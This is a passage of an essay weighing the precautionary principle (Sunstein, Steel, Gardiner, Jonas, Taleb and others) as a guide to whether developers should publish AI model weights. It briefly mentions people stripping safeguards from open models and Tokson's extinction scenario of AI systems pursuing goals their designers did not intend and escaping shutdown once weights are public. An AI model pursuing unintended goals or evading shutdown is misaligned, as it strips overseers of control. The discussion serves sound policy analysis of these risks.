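Max More argues that precaution leads societies in the wrong direction, while the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle cannot guide them at all, because every available choice violates it, including doing nothing. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) writes that precautions create risks of their own, so the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates".

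In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) argues only against a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation of any possible threat to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however costly the rules. A risk needs some scientific plausibility to count, but very little. He calls weak versions, such as the one in the Rio Declaration, "unobjectionable and important". The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations adopted in 1982, comes close to the strong version because it says activities should not go ahead while their potential adverse effects are "not fully understood".

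### The objection in six steps

One of Sunstein's examples is a dispute from the start of George W. Bush's presidency over arsenic in American drinking water. The limit was 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration had tried to lower it to 10. For that choice, the argument goes like this:

1. A strong precautionary principle forbids any course of action that carries a plausible risk to health, safety or the environment.
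2. Leaving the limit at 50 carries such a risk. In the worst case, more than 100 people a year would die as a result. The principle therefore forbids leaving the limit alone.
3. Lowering the limit to 10 carries such risks too. The Environmental Protection Agency feared that the expense would push some people off public supplies and onto private wells, which have high levels of contamination. The change would also cost over $200 million a year, and spending on that scale may itself cost lives, because poorer people are less healthy.
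4. Nothing in the principle exempts risks that come from regulation, so it forbids lowering the limit as well.
5. A limit somewhere between 10 and 50 leaves part of the danger from arsenic and adds part of the cost. The principle forbids that too.
6. No option remains, so the principle cannot help anyone choose.

The argument rests mostly on the claim that precautions can kill. Sunstein cites estimates that one person dies for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million of regulatory cost. The middle figure comes from one of the most careful studies. By these estimates, the lower limit's cost of $200 million a year would lead to about 29, 13 or 4 deaths annually. The limit might save anywhere from six to over 100 lives a year, so it could save many more people than it kills, or fewer.

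Sunstein doesn't vouch for any of these figures and grants that researchers dispute the link between regulatory costs and deaths, but his argument doesn't depend on the link being certain. If speculative evidence is enough to justify action against arsenic, speculative evidence that the precaution kills people has to count as well. Anyone who dismisses the deaths from lost income as too uncertain must hold the evidence on arsenic to the same standard.

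Precautions can also create risks by depriving people of benefits or pushing them towards a substitute. Long testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but it also makes patients wait for good ones. A country that bans nuclear power is likely to burn more coal. When the Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban asbestos, the substitutes had risks too.

### Why the principle still seems to give guidance

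Many people think they can use strong precaution to make decisions, even though, by Sunstein's argument, it forbids every choice. Part of the explanation is self-interest. European farmers, for instance, invoked precaution to keep out American competitors who grew genetically modified crops. But Sunstein's explanation in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* is mainly psychological. People notice only some of the risks in a situation, and they can follow a rule that forbids risk as long as they overlook the others. Five habits of thought determine which risks they notice.

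The availability heuristic is the tendency to judge a danger by how easily examples of it come to mind. For example, air travel worries the public, while heat waves get little attention. Probability neglect means thinking about how bad an outcome would be without considering how likely it is. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, people took far more precautions than the odds justified, and some, such as driving farther than usual, probably put them in greater danger.

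Loss aversion makes people mind losing something more than they would enjoy gaining its equivalent, so they worry about what a new technology might take from them and think less about what they'd miss without it. Many people also believe that nature is benevolent, so they look for danger in human interventions and treat leaving things alone as safe. Finally, people who concentrate on one problem tend to neglect how solving it would affect the rest of the system. Sunstein thinks this explains some disagreements between experts and the public, in which the experts consider an activity's benefits as well as its harms and the public considers only the harms.

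All five could distort a decision about model weights, though not always in favour of withholding them. An engineered epidemic is easy to picture, whereas nobody will see the research that an unpublished model would have made possible. But people have no past AI-assisted epidemic to remember, so availability may lead them to underrate the danger. Loss aversion might make the public wary of a new open model and equally unwilling to give up the ones it already uses. People may also assume that the world without the new model is safe, a rough counterpart to belief in a benevolent nature, even though hospitals in that world run software with many undiscovered flaws.

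Sunstein's psychological account explains why someone might overlook the risks on one side of a decision, but it can't show that the risks they do notice are small. A person who ignores probability may still fear the right thing. Sunstein also accepts that people are sometimes unrealistically optimistic and that officials may neglect dangers beyond the short term. These biases are reasons to collect evidence on both sides, and they apply to enthusiasts for open models as much as to people who fear them.

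### Publishing and withholding under strong precaution

The objection also applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a capable model. Each row of the table pairs a risk of publishing the model with a comparable risk of withholding it.

| If the developer publishes the weights | If the developer withholds them |
|---|---|
| An attacker uses the model to find a flaw in a hospital's computers | The hospital's own staff lack a tool that would have found the flaw first |
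| Someone removes the safeguards and shares the altered copy | Users turn to another open model whose safeguards were weaker from the start |
| Later tools give the model dangerous abilities after it is too late to recall it | Outside researchers can't study the model and miss a danger that closed models share |
| Many products inherit the same hidden fault | Many services depend on a few closed models and fail when one of them does |

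Every entry is plausible, and each could lead to deaths. A strong principle therefore forbids both publishing the weights and withholding them. Some entries are much more likely or more serious than others, but any plausible risk is enough to trigger the principle. It also forbids selling access to the model first, because some customers would misuse the service, and a hospital that can't send its records to another company would still go without the model.

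One reply to Sunstein's argument is that withholding a model harms nobody. Some philosophers defend precaution by arguing that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to provide benefits. Steel rejects this as a defence of regulation, because a government that restricts something is acting. The government causes any harm that results from the restriction, whereas protecting the public from somebody else's product is a benefit it provides, so the distinction counts against regulation.

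Steel's reply is about governments, however, and a developer who decides not to release a model is not restricting anyone. For the developer, the distinction between causing harm and failing to help favours withholding the model, even though it counts against a legal ban on publication. Even with that distinction, deciding how many missed benefits should outweigh one harm takes a moral judgment that the precautionary principle doesn't contain.

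### Replies from defenders of precaution

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall accuses Sunstein of attacking a straw man. Randall thinks Sunstein's argument assumes both that any risk, however small, triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. But most formulations of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and the European Environment Agency's case studies suggest that the harms of acting and not acting are typically unequal.

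Randall is right about most formulations, although Wingspread covers any harm to health or the environment. The claim about equality is weaker, because the paralysis objection works whenever both choices carry a risk large enough to trigger the principle, even if one risk is a hundred times larger than the other. The agency also chose cases in which regulators had ignored early warnings, so these can't show how often regulators overreact. Randall's better point is that a sensible principle would account for the difference in size, and that nothing prevents a precautionary principle from doing so.

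In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) respond to the complaints that precaution is ill-defined, absolutist, a value judgement, unscientific and a cause of new risks. They partly concede that the principle is ill-defined, and propose specifying which hazards it covers, how much evidence it requires, what measures it calls for, and whether those measures are mandatory or only permitted. They also accept that precaution involves a value judgement, but argue that the opposing rule, that nobody should act without full proof, involves one too. How sure we need to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Scientists mainly try to avoid reporting an effect that isn't there, whereas a regulator may have more to fear from missing a real one.

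A cautious decision-maker can weigh the same evidence in the same way as anyone else but require less of it before acting. This is a good answer to the charge that precaution is unscientific, since someone who withholds a model because of suggestive test results hasn't rejected the tests.

Only the charges of absolutism and of creating new risks bear on paralysis. To illustrate absolutism, Sandin and colleagues imagine a food colouring, R&D Orange No. 17, that gives each consumer a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of cancer over a 70-year life. If all eight billion people alive ate it, we would expect less than one billionth of a cancer case in total, yet a rule against any possible harm would ban it. They would either require some positive evidence of danger before applying the principle or ignore probabilities below a minimum, known as a *de minimis* level. Using such a cut-off takes less information than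 estimating a probability. Evaluators may be confident that the probability of harm from a small model with little knowledge of biology is below the cut-off without knowing how far below.

A cut-off removes trivial risks, but Steel points out that it doesn't resolve the conflict when the precaution's own risks are above the cut-off. The arsenic dispute has this problem if the danger from private wells is real, as does any release where both columns of the table contain serious risks.

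Sandin and colleagues respond to the charge that precaution creates new risks by blaming the way people frame the decision. A pesticide ban may look cautious if only the harm to the environment is considered, but much less so if the ban could also lead to crop failure and famine. A calculation of expected benefits that left out the famine would be wrong for the same reason, so the fault isn't specific to precaution. This is fair, but it supports Sunstein's point that strong precaution gives clear advice only to people who overlook part of the problem. Sandin and colleagues recommend applying the principle to precautions too, but without some further rule, it then forbids every choice again.

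Sandin later suggested that a precaution is always relative to a context. On this view, giving a surgical patient antibiotics is a precaution against infection, and the principle doesn't contradict itself just because antibiotics also encourage resistant bacteria. Steel replies that nobody has justified leaving a plausible and significant harm out of the decision. The same reply would apply to a company that withheld a model as a precaution against misuse and left the loss to hospitals for a separate decision.

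### Steel's test for a precaution

Steel tests which version of the precautionary principle to use by applying each version to the precautions it recommends. A version combines a particular type of harm, level of evidence and remedy. The remedy must be proportionate to the threat, which for Steel involves two requirements. Consistency requires that the version recommending a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires preferring the less costly precautions among those that meet the consistency requirement.

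Climate policy shows how the test works. Under one version of the precautionary principle, people should phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could, by a scientifically plausible mechanism, lead to a catastrophe. Unchecked warming could severely harm many millions of people, so under this version they should cut emissions. An effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050, which Steel argues would not be an economic catastrophe. The same version therefore gives no reason to reject the tax, and its recommendation is consistent.

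Suppose experts could attach probabilities to the dangers, and that publishing a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe and banning open models had a 1 in 10,000 chance. A version of the precautionary principle that applies to any risk above 1 in 100,000 would forbid both, and one that applies only above 1 in 100 would forbid neither. Only a threshold between the two risks, such as 1 in 5,000, would forbid publication while allowing the ban. Steel's principle doesn't require exact probabilities, but a consistent recommendation still depends on one danger being more serious or better supported than the other. Someone therefore has to compare the two dangers, as Sunstein wanted.

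Whether a precautionary principle limited to catastrophes can recommend withholding model weights depends largely on how drastic the restriction is. It could recommend keeping one model private for six months, because there is no obvious way for that delay to cause a catastrophe. A permanent worldwide ban on open models is harder to justify, because its opponents describe how it could cause one, by giving a few companies or governments control of an indispensable technology. Efficiency would also favour filtering hazardous material out of the training data over withholding the model, if the filtering removed enough of the danger.

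Sometimes every version of the principle that recommends a measure also forbids it. Steel concludes that precaution can't justify the measure in such cases, and gives the example of a pre-emptive war such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This avoids the contradiction, but people who face such a decision must look elsewhere for guidance.

Neil Manson's review of Steel points out that Steel never defines a catastrophe, and that it isn't clear how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. Without a definition, supporters of open models can call the concentration of AI a catastrophe while their opponents call it an inconvenience, and each side will get the answer it wants from the consistency test. Manson also suspects that Steel counts potential harms two or three times, since scientists would interpret the evidence cautiously, officials would prefer cautious rules in general,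 and regulators would then choose a cautious rule for the particular case. A panel evaluating a model could avoid this repeated counting by reporting its best estimate and leaving any safety margin to the decision-makers.

Martin Peterson, who co-wrote *Five charges*, later became a critic of the principle. In 2006 he argued that any serious precautionary rule for choosing between actions is logically inconsistent with reasonable conditions of rational choice. As *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* explains, this left the principle two possible roles, guiding what people believe or constraining their choice of decision rules. Randall replied that Peterson's proof assumes a complete list of outcomes, a full ranking of them and at least their relative likelihoods. With that much information, ordinary risk management works well and nobody needs a precautionary principle. No one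 has a complete list of what people will do with a modified model, so the proof has less force in that case. But this doesn't show that the principle leads to good decisions.

Another defence treats the principle as a partial decision rule, which prescribes caution only in certain situations, such as scientific uncertainty. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* discusses problems for this view. One difficulty arises when the rule stops applying. Suppose the rule requires a developer to withhold a model because of a vague worry about weapons, and careful tests then establish that the risk of disaster is 1 per cent. The uncertainty that gave a special reason for caution is gone, although most people would find the test result more alarming than the original worry. A partial rule therefore needs to fit sensibly with whatever rule replaces it.

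### Which versions survive

The paralysis objection defeats any version of the precautionary principle that requires strict controls on every plausible harm and ignores the harm those controls may do. It does not defeat weak versions, as Sunstein always said, or stronger versions that apply only to grave harms, require some evidence, and hold the precaution to the same standard as the activity. These stronger versions can still require a developer to withhold a model before anyone has proved it dangerous.

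Wingspread is harder to classify. It fails if read as an absolute rule against anything that threatens harm. But Sunstein, like More, leaves out its clause on examining the alternatives. With that clause included, Wingspread calls for considering the risks on both sides, though it gives no method for weighing them against each other.

Sunstein also considers the practical defence that without the principle, governments would neglect the environment and the distant future. He accepts that this is sometimes true, but replies that environmental interests can be on both sides, as with nuclear power, and that the people who would benefit from a new technology may be just as easy to neglect. With AI, governments may overlook both future victims of misuse and patients who would have benefited from a tool that nobody built, because neither group lobbies.

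Sunstein's reply to the argument from fairness is similar. Action on climate change may help poor countries most, and he regards this as one of the strongest reasons for aggressive regulation of greenhouse gases, provided the regulation doesn't harm those countries badly. But restrictions on genetically modified food may hurt the poor most, and a ban on the pesticide DDT is probably justified in rich countries but likely to do harm in at least some poor ones. Whether withholding a model's weights protects vulnerable people or deprives them of something useful also varies from place to place.

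### Cost-benefit and breakeven analysis

Instead of strong precaution, Sunstein favors cost-benefit analysis, which estimates the size and probability of a choice's costs and benefits and compares the totals. From 2009 to 2012, he had a chance to apply it as head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations. The approach is hard to object to for the parts of a release decision that people can measure, such as how much a new model would add to ordinary fraud.

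Steel interprets the Rio wording as excluding any decision rule that cannot produce a decision under uncertainty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this would count against cost-benefit analysis where no probabilities are available. Sunstein's partial answer is breakeven analysis, which tests whether an action would be worthwhile across the range of plausible values.

Sunstein gives the example of a cybersecurity regulation that would cost $100 million and bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation is justified even though experts can't say which part of the range is more likely, because even the smallest benefit exceeds the cost. The same reasoning can favour a technology. If a new use of AI would cause $500 million in harm and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, banning it would be a mistake.

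The method can also show how much a precaution must reduce a risk to be worth its cost. If the precaution costs *C* and the disaster would cost *L*, the precaution breaks even when it reduces the probability of the disaster by *C*/*L*. Suppose that withholding a model for six months would cost society $100 million in lost benefits, and that the disaster would cost $50 billion. The delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 500. If every credible estimate of the reduction lies between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20, experts can agree on the delay without agreeing on the figure. If the estimates run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50, breakeven analysis doesn't settle whether to delay, but it shows experts that they need to work out whether the reduction exceeds 1 in 500.

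It fails completely when the range is too wide. Sunstein describes a technology with benefits of $900 million and a wide spectrum of exceptionally serious harms whose probabilities no one can estimate. In a harder case, the costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or more, and the possible costs include human extinction. Sunstein thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation because experts can usually bound a probability, but he accepts that it occurs. A model that might help someone start an epidemic could be such a case, unless evaluators can establish at least a rough upper limit on the risk.

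### Two narrower precautionary principles

For these harder cases, Sunstein proposes two precautionary principles of his own. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm, and don't know how large or likely it is, should be willing to accept some loss to keep open the option of preventing it later, which gives them time to learn more. How much loss they should accept depends on what they expect to find out and what they give up in the meantime, so the principle can justify a short delay that does little harm without justifying a long one that does a lot.

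This seems to suit model weights very well, because publishing them is permanent, but Sunstein warns that irreversible losses usually lie on both sides of a decision. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and the money a country spends on cutting them is also hard to recover. Every loss is literally irreversible, because time runs in one direction. We therefore can't decide on the basis of irreversibility alone, and also need to know how much people would lose and how difficult it would be to restore.

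Withholding a model has irreversible effects of this kind. If a patient dies because a hospital lacked a useful tool, publishing the weights a month later doesn't help that patient. During a long delay, companies and public services may also build so much on closed systems that switching becomes impractical. The developer can still publish later, but can't recover everything that people lost in the meantime. This weakens the case for delay but doesn't remove it, because a developer who publishes can no longer withhold the model, and the harm that follows may be just as permanent as the losses from waiting. The case for delay therefore has to compare the size of the losses as well as show that publication is irreversible.

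The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst outcomes, even when no one can reliably estimate their probability. Sunstein gives three reasons for it. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians are tempted to delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits long after they leave office. And when probabilities are unknown, ordinary calculation may not be possible. The principle doesn't justify every precaution, since precautions still have costs and risks, and Sunstein would use maximin only in limited circumstances.

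Sunstein has since applied this reasoning to AI, climate change and pandemics. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions. This warning against waiting applies to a government that puts off climate regulation while emissions continue. It is not an argument against a developer who waits to release a model's weights, because keeping them private is itself the precaution.

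### Why Sunstein is not a proactionary

Sunstein and More both object that supporters of precaution ignore the dangers of going without a technology and trust nature too much. They disagree about what should replace precaution. More starts from a presumption of freedom, so the innovator may proceed when the evidence is inconclusive. Sunstein has no such presumption, because people can die from a failure to regulate as well as from regulation. Sunstein writes that a risk, "even a low one", may be enough to justify regulation, whereas More's proportionality component requires the harm to be both significantly probable and severe.

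The earlier comparison of two releases shows the difference. On one reading, More's rule allows a restriction only on the release with the smaller expected toll. Under cost-benefit analysis, the other release is the greater danger because it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing ten million deaths, and the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle gives a further reason to take it seriously. If withholding that model for a few months would have only minor drawbacks and would make the disaster appreciably less likely, Sunstein's approach favours withholding it, even if no objector could prove that anyone would misuse it.

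## Strong precaution against catastrophic technologies

Sunstein would let a developer withhold a dangerous model, but only after comparing what people could lose either way. Some defenders of precaution think a few possible losses are too great for that comparison, and that nobody should risk them even for a large and likely gain. Most of them accept trade-offs for ordinary dangers. This lets them answer the paralysis objection, because a delayed medicine or an expensive regulation is a real loss but not the kind their rules cover. They disagree about what makes catastrophes special, and this affects which models they would keep private.

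### Jonas and the priority of bad forecasts

The German-born American philosopher Hans Jonas made an early and influential argument of this kind in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Jonas never wrote of a "precautionary principle", but scholars generally credit the book with laying the principle's theoretical foundation, according to *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014).

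Jonas argues that the effects of human action used to stay fairly close to the people who acted, but modern technology can alter the lives of distant generations, and our ability to predict those effects hasn't kept up. Because the stakes are so large and the predictions so poor, he concludes that people should give "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". He bases this rule on the axiom that nobody may ever make the existence or essence of humanity "a stake in the hazards of action".

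Jonas calls the method a heuristics of fear. He argues that people know what they would hate to lose sooner than they know what they want, so they have a duty to imagine how a technology might go wrong and to let the thought affect them. Imagining even an improbable disaster can show them what is at stake, and Jonas thinks a moral principle they discover this way holds even if the forecast proves wrong.

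Jonas's principle is stricter than precaution in law, as Bertrand Guillaume (2019) explains in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*. Regulators treat legal precautions as provisional and adjust them as evidence comes in, whereas Jonas expected the uncertainty to remain and thought the mere possibility of catastrophe was enough to justify precaution. *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks* gives a milder reading, in which pessimistic forecasts get more weight but don't overrule everything else.

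The strict reading would rule out publishing almost any capable model, since someone can usually describe a way for it to contribute to the end of humanity. The milder reading is more useful. If one credible forecast is that a model will speed up medical research and another is that it will help someone start a lethal epidemic, the developer should give more weight to the second. Open release also resembles the disasters that worried Jonas most, processes that people start but that then "run away from us on their own momentum". He was less concerned about nuclear war, which he thought fear would probably prevent.

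Jonas also defended the people who make such forecasts. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes him as writing that a prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming", so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists when things turn out better. If a company keeps a model private because of a warning and no epidemic follows, the warning may still have been right. But there would also have been no epidemic if the warning had been baseless. We therefore have to judge such forecasts by their reasoning and any supporting tests, since their track record is of little use.

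Jonas doubted that democracies would accept the sacrifices he thought necessary, and he raised the possibility of a benign tyranny and even of Plato's "noble lie". Critics have called him an eco-authoritarian. Dinneen replies that these passages themselves use the heuristics of fear to get readers to change voluntarily while they still can. Even so, they raise a problem for strong precaution. The axiom protects the essence of humanity as well as its existence, and a government powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe might destroy the freedom that Jonas wanted to preserve.

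### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Maximin is a more exact rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two options. Under option A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. Under option B, you will receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B, because a slap on the wrist is better than being shot. The example supports maximin only because nobody knows the odds. If you knew that A would almost certainly pay out and B would almost certainly bring the slap, you might reasonably choose A.

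The political philosopher John Rawls used maximin to defend principles of justice, and thought it suited only situations with three special features. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Gardiner adapted these features to environmental policy and added a requirement that the threat be realistic. Under this "Rawlsian core precautionary principle", people should avoid the worst case when four conditions hold:

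1. They have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little for what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.
4. The threat is realistic.

Gardiner argues that climate change meets the conditions. The climate's complexity makes the size and timing of the damage uncertain, the damage could be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable for the world economy.

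For an open-weight model, whether the first and third conditions (no reliable probabilities and an unacceptable outcome) hold depends on the harm. Both are plausible for an engineered epidemic, since nobody has a reliable probability for it and few people would accept the outcome. Neither is plausible for ordinary fraud, because insurers can measure it and victims usually survive it.

Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of precaution for climate decisions, writes that all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that it applies only to realistic possibilities, not to "a far-fetched fantasy". Anthropic's admission that it couldn't rule out its model helping a state weapons programme doesn't by itself meet this realism condition, because failing to rule out a danger is weaker than having a reason to expect it. Anyone who calls a threat realistic should be able to explain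 its mechanism by saying which step of an attack the model makes easier, who currently fails at that step, and why the remaining steps wouldn't stop them.

*Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), which proposes how US agencies should assess extreme risks, objects that any such threshold depends on probabilities. We might accept a 0.01 per cent risk of an accident at a nuclear plant but not a 0.001 per cent risk of a new pathogen leaking from a laboratory, so the threshold has to vary with the stakes, and setting it takes numbers. Phillips-Robins concludes that people might as well use those numbers for cost-benefit analysis. That goes too far, since we can judge that a threat has a credible mechanism without knowing whether its probability is 0.1 or 5 per cent. But Gardiner still needs rough judgments of likelihood.

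Gardiner's second condition, that we care little about the gains we give up, is the hardest to meet because, as Sunstein points out, eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. But a decision not to publish one model's weights rarely threatens all of those gains. If the developer sells access instead, many people still get help with research and software. They lose only what publication would have added, such as the ability to run the model on a hospital's own machines.

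Gardiner similarly judges the cost of climate policy by what the world could manage in comparison with the danger. On this relative reading, the condition is plausible for a delay of a few months when similar models are available, but implausible for a permanent ban on open models. Unlike Rawls's chooser, who gives up their own gains, a developer who withholds a model gives up other people's gains, and some of those people may care a great deal about them.

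Even when all four conditions hold, maximin may not favour withholding. An engineered epidemic is possible whether or not this developer publishes, because someone could cause one with another model or with no model at all. If an epidemic is the worst outcome in both cases, maximin ranks publishing and withholding equally. Phillips-Robins raises the same objection about pandemic policy, where every measure leaves some chance of the worst case. To use maximin to choose between the options, a developer would have to consider only disasters that publication itself might cause, or estimate how much publication raises the probability of disaster. The second approach is more sensible, but it reintroduces probability.

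*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, rejects the search for a single precautionary principle. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation and argues that together they match our intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does, although they cannot be ranked from weak to strong. The same applies to AI developers, who can filter training data, delay publication or arrange outside tests. These measures address different dangers, and a developer can combine them without first deciding how strong a precautionary principle to adopt.

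### Four objections to maximin

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty, ordered from what he considers the weakest to the strongest. The first is that the argument is trivial. If people could remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for a dollar, they obviously should. But real precautions require much larger sacrifices. Drastic cuts in emissions raise energy prices, and eliminating the worst case for every pandemic might mean keeping everyone at home indefinitely. Defending maximin in such cases would mean dropping the condition that people care little about the gains it gives up, which Sunstein thinks is far from obviously right. A defender can at least reply that the argument matters even in the easy cases, because officials who refuse to act without a probability would get those wrong too.

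Economists also objected to Rawls that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Suppose option A has a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth and a 0.0001 per cent chance of a terrible outcome, while option B has a 60 per cent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 per cent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin requires choosing B, which seems absurd. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 per cent chance of a serious long-term defect that the trials missed. Under maximin, the regulator would have to reject it.

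Sunstein thinks this objection fails because such examples supply the probabilities that are missing under Knightian uncertainty. The objection has some force, however, when people know the range a probability falls in. If the chance of disaster certainly lies between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, insisting on eliminating it no matter what must be sacrificed is extremely cautious, even though nobody knows the exact figure.

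A more radical objection is that Knightian uncertainty doesn't exist. The economist Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they gave a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal one. Phillips-Robins supports this with a Dutch book argument. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if an attack happens, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, spends $1.20 to win exactly $1. People can avoid such losses by having consistent probabilities or by refusing to bet, but Phillips-Robins argues that policymakers can't refuse, because doing nothing is also a choice with consequences.

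Sunstein answers that people's choices reveal their beliefs but don't show that those beliefs have any basis. An observer could also infer probabilities from the decisions his two Labradors make about cars and mysterious noises. Both sides have a point. Suppose publishing a model would bring $1 billion in benefits and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. A developer who publishes for those benefits is acting as if publication raised the chance of disaster by less than 1 in 1,000. There may be no good evidence for that figure, but stating it lets other people ask what supports it.

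The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. He agrees that it is rare in most regulation, but adds that exotic cases do arise and that "we are living with some of them".

He himself thinks the use of maximin should depend on two comparisons, which people can often make without probabilities: how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. If a technology could bring $2 billion a year and its worst outcome is a loss of $10 million, banning it would be foolish. If it could bring $10 million a year and its worst outcome were a loss of $2 billion, maximin would look much better.

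Sunstein also warns that a society facing many uncertain catastrophes could spend everything on preventing one and have nothing left for harms that are 90 per cent likely. He considers it significant that nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which earlier writers gave as good cases for maximin, now look "badly out of date" as examples.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than dislike of unknown probabilities. Risk-avoidance means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known. Partial rules lose their special reason for caution once tests estimate the probability of harm, but a risk-avoiding developer would still give a known chance of disaster more weight than a probability-weighted average does.

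### A maximin argument for regulating AI

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, published on the law and security site Lawfare, the legal scholar Matthew Tokson (2024) applies to AI the maximin rule, which favours the policy with the best worst-case outcome. The computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil had argued that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of AI extinction risks that nobody can quantify. Tokson replies that regulators have long acted on risks they could only guess at, such as those from climate change and pandemics, and that they may use maximin when a new technology creates a more than trivial risk of catastrophe and its costs and benefits are uncertain. Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more, and concludes that meaningful regulation is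 better than waiting for precise figures.

Tokson also argues that the estimates have some basis. A forecaster can break the danger into parts and look for precedents for each. Computers already exceed human ability in some narrow fields, existing AI systems sometimes pursue goals their designers didn't intend, and the rise of humans has increased other species' extinction rate to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. The forecaster can then multiply the probabilities of the parts to get a rough estimate of the overall probability.

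These two arguments are in tension, because better estimates make the situation less like the one for which Gardiner recommends maximin. If the probability is anywhere near 10 per cent, maximin is hardly necessary, since the expected loss alone would justify expensive precautions. Tokson also concedes that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it prevented probably outweighed the harm, which is a cost-benefit test. The arguments better support the modest conclusion that imprecise estimates are no excuse for ignoring a danger.

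The argument also has a gap when applied to publishing model weights. Tokson's extinction scenario is about building AI that is more capable than people and has the wrong goals, and such a system could be dangerous even on its developer's own servers. Publishing the weights makes the danger worse because the developer can no longer shut the system down everywhere, but keeping them private would not make the system safe. The measure Tokson endorsed, a proposed California law imposing basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, is also much milder than a literal use of maximin would suggest.

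### The ruin argument

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues make the most mathematical case for strong precaution in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They would apply it only to actions whose harm could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, such as human extinction. Anyone proposing such an action would have to show with near-certainty that it is safe. For harm that stays local, they recommend ordinary risk management.

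Their model is a gambler who loses everything and can't return to the table. Someone may survive one small risk of ruin, find the next equally reasonable, and go on until one of them is fatal. If each of *n* independent actions has a probability *p* of causing ruin, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of ruin is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each release of a model had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing ruin, the overall chance of ruin would be about 63 per cent after 100 releases and about 95 per cent after 300. Taleb, Read and their colleagues mention a risk of one in ten thousand. At that level, the overall chance would be about 1 per cent after 100 actions and about 63 per cent after 10,000.

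As *n* grows, ruin becomes practically certain if *p* doesn't shrink. If the first action had a 1 per cent chance of causing ruin and each later one had half the chance of the one before, the total would never reach 2 per cent. The argument is therefore strongest against people who keep taking the same risk without learning how to reduce it.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts for all future time, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. But this argument would give a developer no reason to prefer the safer of two models, because infinity multiplied by one in a billion is the same as infinity multiplied by one half. Phillips-Robins finds infinite harm implausible because people accept small risks of death for the sake of other things.

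Most of the argument for strong precaution requires only that a catastrophe have a large finite cost. The judge Richard Posner put the cost of extinction at no less than $600 trillion, which makes even a one-in-a-million chance of it an expected loss of at least $600 million. Phillips-Robins warns, however, that such calculations can let barely credible claims dominate a decision. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a minute chance of destroying the Earth, and placing a high enough value on survival would have justified banning them. Agencies should therefore have a convincing explanation of the danger as well as a numerical estimate.

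The argument about connected systems is better. Small, independent errors tend to cancel out. But when people and institutions depend on each other, one failure can set off others, as happened in the 2008 financial crisis. Extreme events then become far more common than a bell curve would suggest, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. For example, Phillips-Robins reports that the S&P 500 share index once rose by 50.3 per cent in one month, whereas a bell curve with the same average and spread would have given a maximum monthly rise of around 16 per cent over 150 years.

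Taleb and colleagues conclude that people who distrust scientific models should be more cautious. Suppose losses follow a bell curve and any loss above a fixed limit causes ruin. If the limit is four standard deviations above the average, about 1 loss in 32,000 exceeds it. If the spread doubles but the average stays the same, the limit is only two standard deviations above the average, and about 1 loss in 44 exceeds it. Brooks, who defends open release, would discount estimates that deserve little confidence, but where such a limit exists, poor estimates are a reason to stay further from it.

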